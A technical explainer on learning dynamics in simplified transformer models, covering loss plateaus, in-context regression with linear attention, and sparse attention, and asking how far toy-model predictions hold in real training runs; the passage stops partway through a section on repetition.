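# Do results from simplified transformer models hold in real training runs?

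## What simplified transformer models leave out

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks whose central operation, attention, combines information from different positions in a sequence. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which can number in the billions. Training changes these weights in many small steps so that the model predicts text better. Nobody can solve the equations of such a training run on paper, so theorists who want to know why a transformer learns one thing before another, or why its progress stalls and then resumes, study toy models. In these, the transformer and the task are simple enough that theorists can describe mathematically how the weights change. A common toy model has a single attention layer, random vectors instead of words, and an idealised optimiser (the rule that changes the weights).

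In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend solvable models of learning by comparing them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which give physicists intuition about much wider classes of systems. They also acknowledge that each nonlinear toy model captures only part of the dynamics, and that no common framework connects these partial accounts. A theorem about a toy model is therefore at most a prediction about real training runs.

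### How a language model learns to predict text

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights.

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, is

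Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the length of a key. For one position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, which gives one score per position. It divides the scores by √d_k, because dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and without the division this kind of attention did worse than a rival kind when d_k was large. The softmax function then turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1, by replacing each z_j with exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. In a language model each position may draw only on itself and on earlier positions, since the later tokens are what the model has to predict.

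A final matrix converts the output into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8.

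Some tokens occur far more often than others. According to Zipf's law, the kth most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) found this a reasonable approximation for OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It applied both to single words and to the words that follow a given word. If the law held exactly for such a vocabulary, the most common word would make up about 10% of the text, the 100 most common just over half, and the 5,000 rarest about 7%. This imbalance is one proposed reason why some optimisers perform so differently from others on language.

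### Gradient descent, gradient flow, Adam and sign descent

Let θ stand for all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeats the step

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

in which η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step with a gradient estimated from a small batch of data, so each step contains some random error. Gradient flow is what remains when the steps become infinitely small and the error disappears:

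dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Time in this equation corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η. With η = 0.001, one unit of time is a thousand steps.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models together with its variant AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight. Writing g for the current gradient of that weight, Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the step as

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,
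θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. At step n, Adam corrects for this by using m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ⁿ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ⁿ). The suggested settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

If every gradient were a hundred times larger, m̂ would grow a hundredfold and so would √v̂, and the step would stay the same. On the very first step m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so each weight moves by η in the direction that lowers the loss, however steep or shallow the slope. Later the ratio m̂/√v̂ stays close to +1 or −1 as long as the gradient keeps its sign and rough size, and shrinks towards zero when the gradient is mostly noise. Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent,

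θ ← θ − η sign(∇L(θ)),

which gives every weight the full step every time. Take two weights with gradients of 1 and 0.001. Gradient descent moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second; sign descent moves both equally far.

### Why a loss curve can stay flat

In many toy models the loss barely changes for a long stretch and then drops quickly. The flat stretch is a plateau, and a model with two weights is enough to produce one. Its loss is

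L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²,

so training should bring the product w₁w₂ to 1. The slope with respect to w₁ is −w₂(1 − w₁w₂), and the slope with respect to w₂ is −w₁(1 − w₁w₂). If both weights start at the same value w, they stay equal, and gradient flow becomes

dw/dt = w(1 − w²).

When w is close to zero, the right-hand side is too, because each weight can lower the loss only in proportion to the size of the other, and both are tiny.

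Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this equation exactly. Set u = w². Then du/dt = 2u(1 − u), and separating the variables and integrating from u₀ to u gives

t = ½ ln[ u(1 − u₀) / (u₀(1 − u)) ].

Going from w = 0.01 to w = 0.5 (u₀ = 0.0001, u = 0.25) takes t ≈ 4.06. Starting from w = 0.0001 instead (u₀ = 10⁻⁸) takes t ≈ 8.66. The same formula gives the other entries below.

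| Starting value of w | Time to w = 0.1 (loss 0.49) | Time to w = 0.5 (loss 0.28) | Time to w = 0.9 (loss 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 4.06 | 5.33 |
| 0.0001 | 6.91 | 8.66 | 9.94 |

The starting weight w₀ affects only how long a run takes to reach w = 0.1. The two runs are identical from there on, and before that the loss stays close to its initial 0.5. While w is small, w² is negligible next to 1, so dw/dt ≈ w and the weight grows exponentially, as w₀eᵗ. It therefore grows tenfold every ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of time. A start ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units, and a start a hundred times smaller lengthens it by 4.6, which is the difference between the rows. For small w₀, the time for w to reach 0.5 is very close to ln(1/w₀) − 0.55. The plateau lengthens this way under gradient flow, but not under sign descent, whose steps do not shrink with the gradient.

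The point w₁ = w₂ = 0 is a saddle point, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Here the loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Gradient flow never leaves the saddle if it starts exactly there, and leaves slowly if it starts nearby.

The loss can plateau more than once when there are several patterns to learn. Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, and found starting conditions under which the network splits into independent copies of the two-weight model. In each copy, the target is s, the strength of one pattern in the data, instead of 1. Learning a pattern takes roughly (1/s) ln(s/u₀), so stronger patterns are learned first. Two copies with targets 2 and 1, both starting from w = 0.0001, are half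 learned at times 4.78 and 9.21, so the loss falls in two steps with a flat stretch between them. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a network with a nonlinear activation function on the same task and obtained similar curves, but they warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training lingers near one saddle point after another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proves that, for deep linear networks in general, gradient flow from a very small start leaves the origin and approaches a first saddle, but it only conjectures what happens at later ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) studies an even simpler network, in which the weights jump between saddles. A similar pattern appears in the simplified attention model of *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*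 (2026), where attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) become active one at a time. Each drop in that model's loss marks a newly learned feature, and the model always learns the strongest remaining feature next.

### What a typical analysis changes, and why

*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model that keeps discrete tokens, the softmax and the cross-entropy loss but simplifies nearly everything else. This model is still closer to a real transformer than the ones other theorists use.

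Simplified models replace Adam with gradient flow because one can often write down a solution to a differential equation, and because gradient flow conserves quantities that discrete steps do not. In the two-weight model, w₁² − w₂² stays constant, which reduces two unknowns to one. Simon and colleagues describe related conservation laws in larger networks, including one for query and key matrices, and report that SGD breaks them weakly and predictably. Large steps are a bigger problem because gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the loss is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the curvature is 2, so gradient descent cannot settle there with a learning rate above 1, whereas gradient flow has no such limit. When researchers train ordinary networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the curvature commonly rises to about 2/η and stays near that value,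 a regime known as the edge of stability. Even then, according to later work that Simon and colleagues review, a smooth averaged flow plus an oscillation describes the loss well.

A simplified model can remove gradient noise by replacing the gradient of a batch with its average over all possible data. Chen and colleagues let both the number of sequences and their length go to infinity, which makes the gradient a fixed function of the weights and the token frequencies. Their analysis therefore leaves out any effect of an unrepresentative batch, or of a rare token that is missing from many batches.

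Analyses of simplified models often start with much smaller weights than is standard. The standard rule gives each weight a random size of about one over the square root of the layer's width, or about 0.03 for a width of 1,000, so that a thousand such contributions add up to a signal of ordinary strength. Much smaller weights put the model close to a saddle point, where the equations of motion are almost linear and can be solved direction by direction. Chen and colleagues show that this approximation holds for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size, which is long enough for the fastest-growing direction to dominate the others, but this is not guaranteed with standard initialisation.

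Many theorists use vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution as inputs, which simplifies the mathematics. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett, 2026) illustrates the benefit. The keys x′ are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and a query x gives each key a weight proportional to exp(xᵀVx′), where V is a single matrix that merges the query and key matrices. Multiplying a Gaussian density by this exponential only shifts its centre, so over an infinitely long context the weighted average of the keys is exactly ΣVᵀx, which contains no softmax. After a change of coordinates, the loss is a constant plus ½‖ŨṼᵀ − X‖², which is the two-weight loss with matrices in place of numbers. The reduction to ΣVᵀx does not work for tokens from a finite vocabulary.

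Artificial data is a further simplification. Chen and colleagues generate sequences from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. The current token repeats with a fixed probability, and otherwise a new one is drawn according to fixed frequencies. One attention layer is enough for this task. They also begin with one frequent token and a group of equally rare ones. Because the rare tokens are interchangeable, they can track two groups instead of the whole vocabulary. In real text, tokens can depend on much earlier ones, and word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which no two words are equally common.

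Some analyses replace the cross-entropy loss with a squared error. Kunstner and Bach do so in a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a single matrix of weights. With the squared error, the problem splits into separate equations, one for each pair of current and next tokens. Each gradient step multiplies the error for a pair by 1 − ηπ, where η is the step size and π is the frequency of the current token. Under cross-entropy, the equations don't separate in this way, because the softmax makes the error for each possible next token depend on the scores of all the others. The weights can also grow without limit, since no finite score gives a token a probability of exactly 1.

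Real transformers stack dozens of layers, most with several attention heads, and alternate attention with other kinds of layer. Theorists usually study a single attention layer because, with more, the gradient of each layer depends on the current state of all the others. Many also drop the softmax, which leaves linear attention, whose output is a polynomial in the weights and inputs. Goel and colleagues point out that earlier theory that kept the softmax never analysed several attention layers training at once. Their analysis does, but for Gaussian data, a regression task and an optimiser they designed for the purpose.

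Finally, simplified models often leave out normalisation layers. LayerNorm, the best known, rescales each vector to a standard size before the next operation, so a tiny vector comes out as large as any other. The calculation breaks down at exactly zero, the point around which small-initialisation analyses build their approximations. Chen and colleagues leave LayerNorm, multiple heads and multiple layers to future work.

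### Four levels of transfer

A toy model can match a training run in some respects but not others, so the table separates four kinds of claim. The middle column gives the version of each claim that follows from the two-weight model and its copies.

| Level of transfer | Example of a prediction | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the loss curve | The loss stays flat, drops, and may repeat this in steps. | The real loss falls smoothly where the toy model has a plateau. |
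| Order of learning | Stronger patterns come before weaker ones. | The real model learns a weaker pattern first, or learns both together. |
| Rate | Learning time grows with ln(1/initial size) and falls roughly as 1/s. | Measured times follow a different formula. |
| Response to an intervention | Strengthening a pattern in the data shortens the wait for it. | The same change to real training data has no effect, or the opposite one. |

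If every plateau in a run lasts three times as long as predicted, however small the starting weights, the prediction is wrong only about the rate. Changing the optimiser alone can make the predicted order wrong. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with a simplified form of Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of an update across the different directions of a weight matrix. Under gradient flow, the heads of a linear attention layer grow one at a time while the rest stay near zero. With the same model and data, the heads no longer grow one at a time under the simplified Muon.

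Predictions of how fast a model learns are the least likely to hold under Adam, because its steps do not scale with the gradient and the conversion between steps and gradient-flow time no longer applies. Predictions of how a model responds to an intervention require less precision. If a simplified model predicts that doubling a pattern's strength halves the time needed to learn it, and a real model learns it sooner but not in half the time, the predicted direction is still correct.

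## In-context linear regression with linear attention

Theorists often use linear regression to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) traces this choice to 2022 work by Garg and colleagues. They trained transformers on regression prompts and found that the predictions closely resembled those of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data.

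### The task, and how one layer solves it

Each prompt contains N example pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q, and the model has to predict the y for x_q. The inputs x are vectors of D numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Λ. Within a prompt, y = wᵀx for every pair and for the query, with the same hidden vector w. Each new prompt gets a new random w, so memorising one w doesn't help. With D = 1, for example, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 3) and (−2, −6), so w = 3 and the correct answer for a query of 0.5 is 1.5.

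Each pair enters the model as a single vector, x stacked on y, with a zero in place of the query's missing y. Linear attention has no softmax, so the score of an example is also its weight in the average. After theorists remove some weights that this task does not need, the prediction of one attention head is

ŷ = v βᵀU x_q, with β = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ.

Here U is the product of the key and query matrices, and v is one entry of the value matrix. The head compares the query with each example's x, multiplies the result by that example's y, and averages the products.

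Since y = wᵀx, the vector β equals Λ̂w, where Λ̂ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. In a long prompt Λ̂ is close to Λ, so the head recovers w if vU = Λ⁻¹. In the small example, β = (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5 and the inputs have a mean square of 2.5, so w = 7.5/2.5 = 3. But the head cannot compute the 2.5 from the prompt. It has to use a fixed value from training, which can be badly wrong for a prompt with only two examples.

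Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow, from a suitable random start, brings a single layer of this kind to the lowest possible loss. They also showed that the trained layer predicts poorly when the covariance of the inputs changes. If the inputs have variance 1 in training but variance 4 in a new, long prompt, β is about 4w and the prediction is four times too large. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not fix this. Larger, nonlinear transformers were more accurate under such shifts, especially after training on varied prompts, so this weakness of the toy model does not fully carry over.

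The head's formula also describes a step of gradient descent. Suppose we fit w to the examples in the prompt by gradient descent, starting from w = 0, with the loss (1/2N) Σ(yₙ − wᵀxₙ)². The gradient at zero is −β, so one step with learning rate η gives w = ηβ and the prediction ηβᵀx_q. A linear attention head with vU = ηI, where I is the identity matrix, computes this same prediction. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, one such step predicts poorly. A head that has learned Λ⁻¹ does better because it in effect uses a different learning rate for each direction.

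### Merged weights give one drop

Theorists often merge a transformer's key and query matrices into one matrix, because only their product affects the output. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained both versions from small initial weights, using gradient descent on the squared error of the prediction for the query. They found that merging the matrices changes the loss curve.

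With merged weights and H heads, the prediction is Σᵢ vᵢβᵀUᵢx_q. Each term multiplies two trained quantities, vᵢ and Uᵢ, by numbers that depend only on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the layer as a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the D² products of an entry of β and an entry of x_q. Gradient flow in this network has two kinds of fixed point (points where the gradient is zero), the saddle where all weights are zero and the weights that minimize the loss. Training stays near the saddle for a while and then moves to the minimum, so the loss has one plateau and one drop.

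If Λ is the identity matrix, the sum s of the squared value weights follows

τ ds/dt = 2s(√D − αs), with α = 1 + (1 + D)/N,

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. Apart from the constants, this is the equation for u = w² in the two-weight model, and the plateau again lengthens only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. For general Λ it lasts about (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀), where w₀ is the initial size of a layer's weights. More heads do not add plateaus. Gradient flow from a small start keeps the matrices Uᵢ of all heads nearly parallel, so the heads differ only in scale. In a simulation with eight heads and D = 4, the loss still dropped once.

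### Separate weights give a staircase

In the simplest version with separate weights, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and the prediction is Σᵢ vᵢ(βᵀkᵢ)(qᵢᵀx_q). Each term now multiplies three trained quantities, vᵢ, kᵢ and qᵢ, and each head can handle only one direction of the input space. The relevant directions are the eigenvectors of Λ, the perpendicular axes along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the inputs along its eigenvector.

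Zhang and colleagues found a fixed point for every subset of these directions, at which the model has learned that subset and ignores the rest. This makes 2ᴰ fixed points, which is more than a million for D = 20. Training from small initial weights visits only D + 1 of them, because the model learns the directions one at a time, from largest variance to smallest. At each fixed point it visits, the model performs principal component regression, which is regression using only the directions learned so far.

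After m directions, the loss is

L_m = tr(Λ) − Σ_{d≤m} λ_d / (1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ_d)/N),

where tr(Λ) is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For very long prompts, L_m is simply the total variance of the directions that the model has yet to learn. Zhang and colleagues simulated a case with N = 31 and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For these values the formula gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. The plateaus of six runs with different random starts matched the predicted levels well.

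With at least D heads, the separate version can represent the same functions as the merged one, and both reach the same solution. Their loss curves differ because a merged head has one value weight for a whole matrix U, so all directions can start growing together. With separate weights, a new head has to grow from near zero for each direction.

Real heads lie between these extremes because each head's key and query matrices contain several pairs of vectors, R per head. With D = 8, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. Once the first pair in a head has grown, the head's value weight is also large, which makes the remaining pairs grow faster. In practice, R times the number of heads usually equals D, so the theory predicts about as many clear plateaus as heads.

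### How long each plateau lasts

To calculate the timing, Zhang and colleagues assumed that only one head changes during a plateau and the drop that follows. They also assumed that its key and query vectors both point along the next direction and have the same length as v, which their simulations and an analysis of the early growth support. All the equations of motion then reduce to one:

τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³(1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N)v⁵.

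The first term contains v² because three weights are multiplied together, so the gradient with respect to each is proportional to the product of the other two. The second term is negligible while v is small but eventually stops the growth.

Set τ = 1 and drop the second term. Integrating dv/dt = λ²v² from a starting value ε gives

1/ε − 1/v(t) = λ²t.

Once v is much larger than ε, the term 1/v(t) is negligible, so the plateau lasts about 1/(λ²ε). For ε = 0.01, this is 100 when λ = 1 and 400 when λ = 0.5. The paper's estimate for the first plateau, τ/(λ²v(0)), is the same expression. The approximation is also accurate. Under the full equation for very long prompts, v grows from 0.01 to 0.5 in 98 units of time when λ = 1 and 392 when λ = 0.5.

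For later plateaus, the formula needs the value of v at the start of that plateau, when the head has already grown a little. For example, if two directions have λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and each has its own aligned head starting at 0.01, the first plateau ends at time 100. By then the second head has reached 1/75, and the second plateau lasts another 300 units, ending 400 units after the start of training. In a real run the starting values are random, and their effects build up. In the simulations, the timing of later drops varied more from run to run.

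The next table applies both plateau formulas to a single input dimension, with τ = 1.

| Starting size of the weights | Merged, λ = 1 | Merged, λ = 0.5 | Separate, λ = 1 | Separate, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

As in the two-weight model, making the initial weights ten times smaller lengthens the merged model's plateau by only a fixed amount, but makes the separate model's plateau ten times longer. Merging the two matrices therefore changes both the shape of the loss curve and the rate of learning, even though it looks like a change of notation. If a theory based on merged weights predicts a single abrupt drop, that drop may be due more to the merging than to the transformer.

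### Softmax, larger initial weights and repeated tasks

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations without some of the simplifications, but they still trained with gradient descent on Gaussian inputs. When they put the softmax back, the merged model's loss still fell in a single drop, and the separate model's loss still fell in several drops with much slower training between them. They did not derive an equation for the timing with softmax.

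Larger initial weights moved the results further from the prediction. They shortened every plateau, and with the largest weights tested, both models' loss curves decayed smoothly from the start. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical initialisations often fall between the two regimes and give curves that look like a mixture of both. Their theory assumes small initial weights, so a real training run without a staircase is not evidence against it, though the theory describes such a run less well.

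Training on every position in the prompt, as language models do, made little difference. The context length n then varies from 1 to N, and the only change the formulas need is to replace 1/N with the average of 1/n. The plateaus moved to new levels, which the adjusted formula again predicted well.

Real text contains many recurring facts and patterns that a model can store in its weights. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues gave a share of the prompts the same fixed w. The merged model learned partly from the prompt and partly by memorising w. The larger the share of prompts with this fixed w, the lower the training loss after the first drop. Some weights that could stay at zero in the original analysis now grow, so its equations no longer cover the whole model.

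### Task diversity in a GPT-2-style model

A harder test is to change the training data and check whether a larger transformer responds as predicted. Earlier experiments found that a transformer leaves its plateau sooner if it trains on several kinds of regression together. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a linear attention layer that has separate weights.

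The paper compares two ways of drawing w. Without diversity, w varies equally along q directions. With diversity, each prompt belongs to one of two tasks, and each task uses only some of the q directions, a few of which both tasks share. The total variance is the same in both settings, but with diversity each shared direction has twice the variance of an unshared one. The weights for the shared directions grow faster and enlarge the value weight v, which applies to all directions, so the larger v also helps the weights for the unshared directions grow.

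Without diversity, most of the training time goes into a plateau of about τ√q/α, where α is now the initial size of the weights. This is the same inverse dependence on the starting size as in the worked example. With diversity, Kwon and colleagues estimate that the plateau shrinks by a factor of

(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ), with κ = n_shared/(n_shared + n_unshared/2),

where n_shared and n_unshared count the two kinds of direction. The factor is smallest at κ = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17, when roughly a tenth of the directions are shared, and the plateau is then about 17% shorter. With 4 shared and 8 unshared directions, as in one of their experiments, the formula gives about 12%. If the tasks share no directions, or all of them, diversity saves nothing. The estimate assumes very small initial weights and an approximate relation between the two groups of weights.

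Kwon and colleagues then trained a GPT-2-style model with 6 layers, 4 heads and softmax attention for 100,000 steps. The loss left its plateau sooner when the tasks were diverse, as predicted. In another run, half the prompts used ordinary linear regression with 10 inputs, and the other half used a sparse version in which only 5 of them affected the output. The test loss fell first on the sparse task and soon after on the full one. This matches the predicted order but only weakly supports the mechanism, because a task with half as many unknowns could be easier for other reasons.

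So the order of learning and the direction of the response carried over to a deeper model. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether the size of the speed-up in this model matches the formula. They report a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 128 but do not name the optimiser for either this model or the linear attention layer they trained. The result therefore cannot show whether the prediction still holds when Adam replaces gradient descent.

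Their theory also predicts where the trained model will fail. If w points at an angle θ away from all directions seen in training, the predicted error with long prompts is q sin²θ plus the noise in the data. At 30 degrees, the model would miss a quarter of the signal. After normalisation, the GPT-2-style model's error approached the predicted level as prompts grew longer. For new combinations of the training directions, its error fell nearly to zero, also as predicted. This limit on unfamiliar rules carried over to a larger transformer much better than the brittleness to unfamiliar inputs that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett described.

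### From regression to categories

Language models predict discrete tokens, so a natural next step is to replace the number y with a category. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers on prompts whose inputs are points on a sphere. Each prompt has its own random class centres, and an input belongs to the class of the nearest centre. The labels are discrete and the loss is cross-entropy, as in a language model, but the inputs are still continuous vectors.

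One step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, starting from zero, now gives the class probabilities

softmax( (η/N) Σ yₙ xₙᵀx_q ),

where yₙ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Each example adds to the score of its own class in proportion to its similarity to the query. A linear attention layer can compute this formula, but training need not find the weights that do so. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore compared a trained layer with an actual gradient step, using 5 classes, 100 examples per prompt and 5 input dimensions. The two made nearly the same predictions and reacted in nearly the same way to small changes in the query.

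Softmax attention learned a different rule. It replaces the similarity xₙᵀx_q with exp(xₙᵀx_q/σ²), divided by the sum of these exponentials over all examples. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a gradient step in a space of nonlinear features, with a step size that depends on the prompt. The width σ determines how sharply the layer focuses on nearby examples, and training adjusts it to the task. When they fixed σ at a poor value, much of the advantage over linear attention disappeared. When they tuned σ but removed the variable step size, accuracy was nearly the same as with full softmax attention, but the loss was higher.

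Some softmax models instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their labels. Two runs on the same task can therefore produce models that use different strategies, which a theory of linear attention would not predict.

### Do language models learn in context by gradient descent?

In experiments on regression and classification, a small transformer trained directly on prompts full of labelled examples can learn a rule close to one gradient step. The match between attention and gradient descent has encouraged the broader claim that a language model that improves after reading examples is in effect training a smaller model as it reads. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett cite Dai and colleagues (2022), who interpret in-context learning in large language models as implicit fine-tuning. The regression and classification experiments don't establish this, because language models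 train on ordinary text and may not learn the same rule.

Min and colleagues (2022) found that altering the labels in a prompt does not drastically impair in-context learning. This counts against the simple form of the claim that in-context learning works by gradient descent, because a gradient step depends on those labels. In the classification formula, random labels would give every class the same score on average, so the prediction would be no better than a guess. Min and colleagues argue that the model uses the examples to identify which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the sequence is structured.

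A rival account by Xie and colleagues (2021) fits this finding more easily. They treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the prompt to work out which pattern from its training is relevant. They proved that this can happen when the training data comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate each token from an unobserved state. Correct labels would help such a model identify the task, but other clues in the prompt might be enough.

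Someone who defends the gradient descent explanation can reply that a language model may already know many of the tasks in such tests, so it hardly needs the labels, whereas in regression with a new random w the labels are the only source of information about the rule. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with w fixed in some prompts, which show that one layer can both memorise a rule and learn from context. This reply supports only a weaker claim, that gradient descent is one of several things a language model may do with its examples.

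The claim that attention performs gradient descent also becomes less specific once it includes softmax attention. In the formula of Dragutinović and colleagues, the layer averages the examples' labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. One could equally call this a form of nearest-neighbour prediction. A good fit to the formula shows which function the layer computes, but it is not evidence for one description over the other.

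A direct test would be to give the same examples to two copies of a pretrained language model, as a prompt for one and as training data for gradient steps on the other, and compare their answers. Another test would be to shuffle the examples in the prompt. A single gradient step adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order does not affect its prediction. If shuffling the prompt changes the language model's answer, the model is doing something other than one such step. The regression and classification experiments cannot settle this question because the researchers trained their transformers on the test task itself.

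## How long attention takes to find one relevant token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, went further than Kwon and colleagues by testing the size of the predicted effects as well as their direction. They worked out how the length of the plateau in a toy model depends on the data, then timed the plateau in transformers trained with Adam on nearly the same task. Both the toy model and the transformers have to learn sparse attention, which puts almost all the attention weight on one or a few tokens.

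### A regression task with one relevant token

Each input is a sequence of T vectors x₁, …, x_T, and each vector has d random Gaussian entries with variance 1/d. The target depends only on the last vector:

y* = W*x_T,

where W* is a fixed d × d matrix. The model has to learn W* and also find out which position matters. With T = 512, the other 511 vectors are pure noise.

The toy model is a stripped-down attention layer,

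y = W Σ αₜxₜ, with (α₁, …, α_T) = softmax(a).

The model has no queries or keys. Training directly adjusts the scores a, one per position, so the attention weights cannot depend on what the vectors contain. The model can find the relevant vector only because it is always in the same position.

All scores start at zero, which gives every vector the attention weight 1/T, and W starts at zero too. Zucchet and colleagues justify the second choice by noting that a random W is almost perpendicular to W* when d is large, and that this perpendicular part soon decays. They also assume that every column of W* has length 1. Under gradient flow, W then remains a multiple of W* and the scores of the irrelevant positions remain equal, so two numbers describe the whole model. The first is w, the size of W in the direction of W*, which should end at √d. The second is Δa, the score of the relevant position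 minus the score of any other. The attention weight on the relevant vector is

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa)),

and the loss is

L = ½ [ (√d − αw)²/d + (1 − α)²w²/(d(T − 1)) ].

The first term is the error in the part of the output that comes from x_T, and the second is the noise from the other vectors. Gradient flow on this loss gives the two equations of the analysis:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1)),

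dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1)) ].

### Why the output weights move first

Every term in the second equation contains w, so Δa cannot change while w is zero. As long as W is zero, the output is zero whatever the attention weights are, so changing them does not affect the loss. The output weights can improve immediately, because even a uniform average contains a 1/T share of the relevant vector, but they improve slowly. At the start, dw/dt = 1/(T√d), which is 1/4,096 for T = 512 and d = 64.

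Once w has grown a little, shifting attention towards x_T lowers the loss, and the extra attention strengthens the gradient on w. The two-weight model has the same feedback, but the length of its plateau depends on the starting weights. Here one factor, α, starts at 1/T, so the plateau is finite even though W starts at exactly zero, and the data determine its length.

### The plateau grows as T√d

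To estimate the length, Zucchet and colleagues linearised the equations around the starting point. For large T and d, and with λ = 1/(T√d), they become

dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa), dΔa/dt = λw,

and the solution is w = sinh(λt), Δa = cosh(λt) − 1. When λt = 0.1, w has reached 0.1 and Δa only 0.005, so the attention clearly lags behind. The approximate loss is ½(1 − λ sinh(2λt)), and it falls to a fraction 1 − ε of its initial value at time

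T_ε ≈ (T√d/2) ln(2εT√d).

(The main text of the paper omits the 2 inside the logarithm, while the appendix includes it.)

In simulations of the toy model, Zucchet and colleagues defined the plateau's length as the time until the loss falls to a fifth of its initial value. The lengths closely followed 1.51 · T^0.99 · d^0.49, which is almost exactly proportional to T√d. This fitted law lacks the logarithm in the linearised formula, which also predicts plateaus about three times too long. For T = 256 and d = 64, the linearised formula with ε = 0.8 gives about 8,300, while the fitted law gives about 2,800.

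The linearised equations miss how quickly attention grows once Δa is no longer small. As long as α is well below 1, it is close to e^Δa/T, and keeping this exponential gives

dw/dt = λe^Δa, dΔa/dt = λwe^Δa.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dΔa/dw = w, so Δa = w²/2. The time needed for w to become large is then

T√d ∫₀^∞ e^(−w²/2) dw = √(π/2) · T√d ≈ 1.25 · T√d.

For T = 256 and d = 64 this is about 2,570, much closer to the fitted law and without a logarithm.

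Zucchet and colleagues also trained the toy model by SGD with batches of 32 sequences, starting from a random W. In five runs with T and d both at 256, the loss, the attention and w followed the two equations quite accurately, so gradient noise and a random start make little difference here.

### Two kinds of repetition

Zucchet and colleagues also studied repetition, first within a sequence, by placing the relevant vector at B positions instead of one. The vector then receives B times as much attention at the start of training, and the plateau shortens to about T√d/B. The fitted exponent of B was −0.99, so doubling B nearly halves the plateau's length.

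For repetition across sequences, they replaced the relevant vector with one special vector in a fraction p of the sequences. The plateau becomes proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

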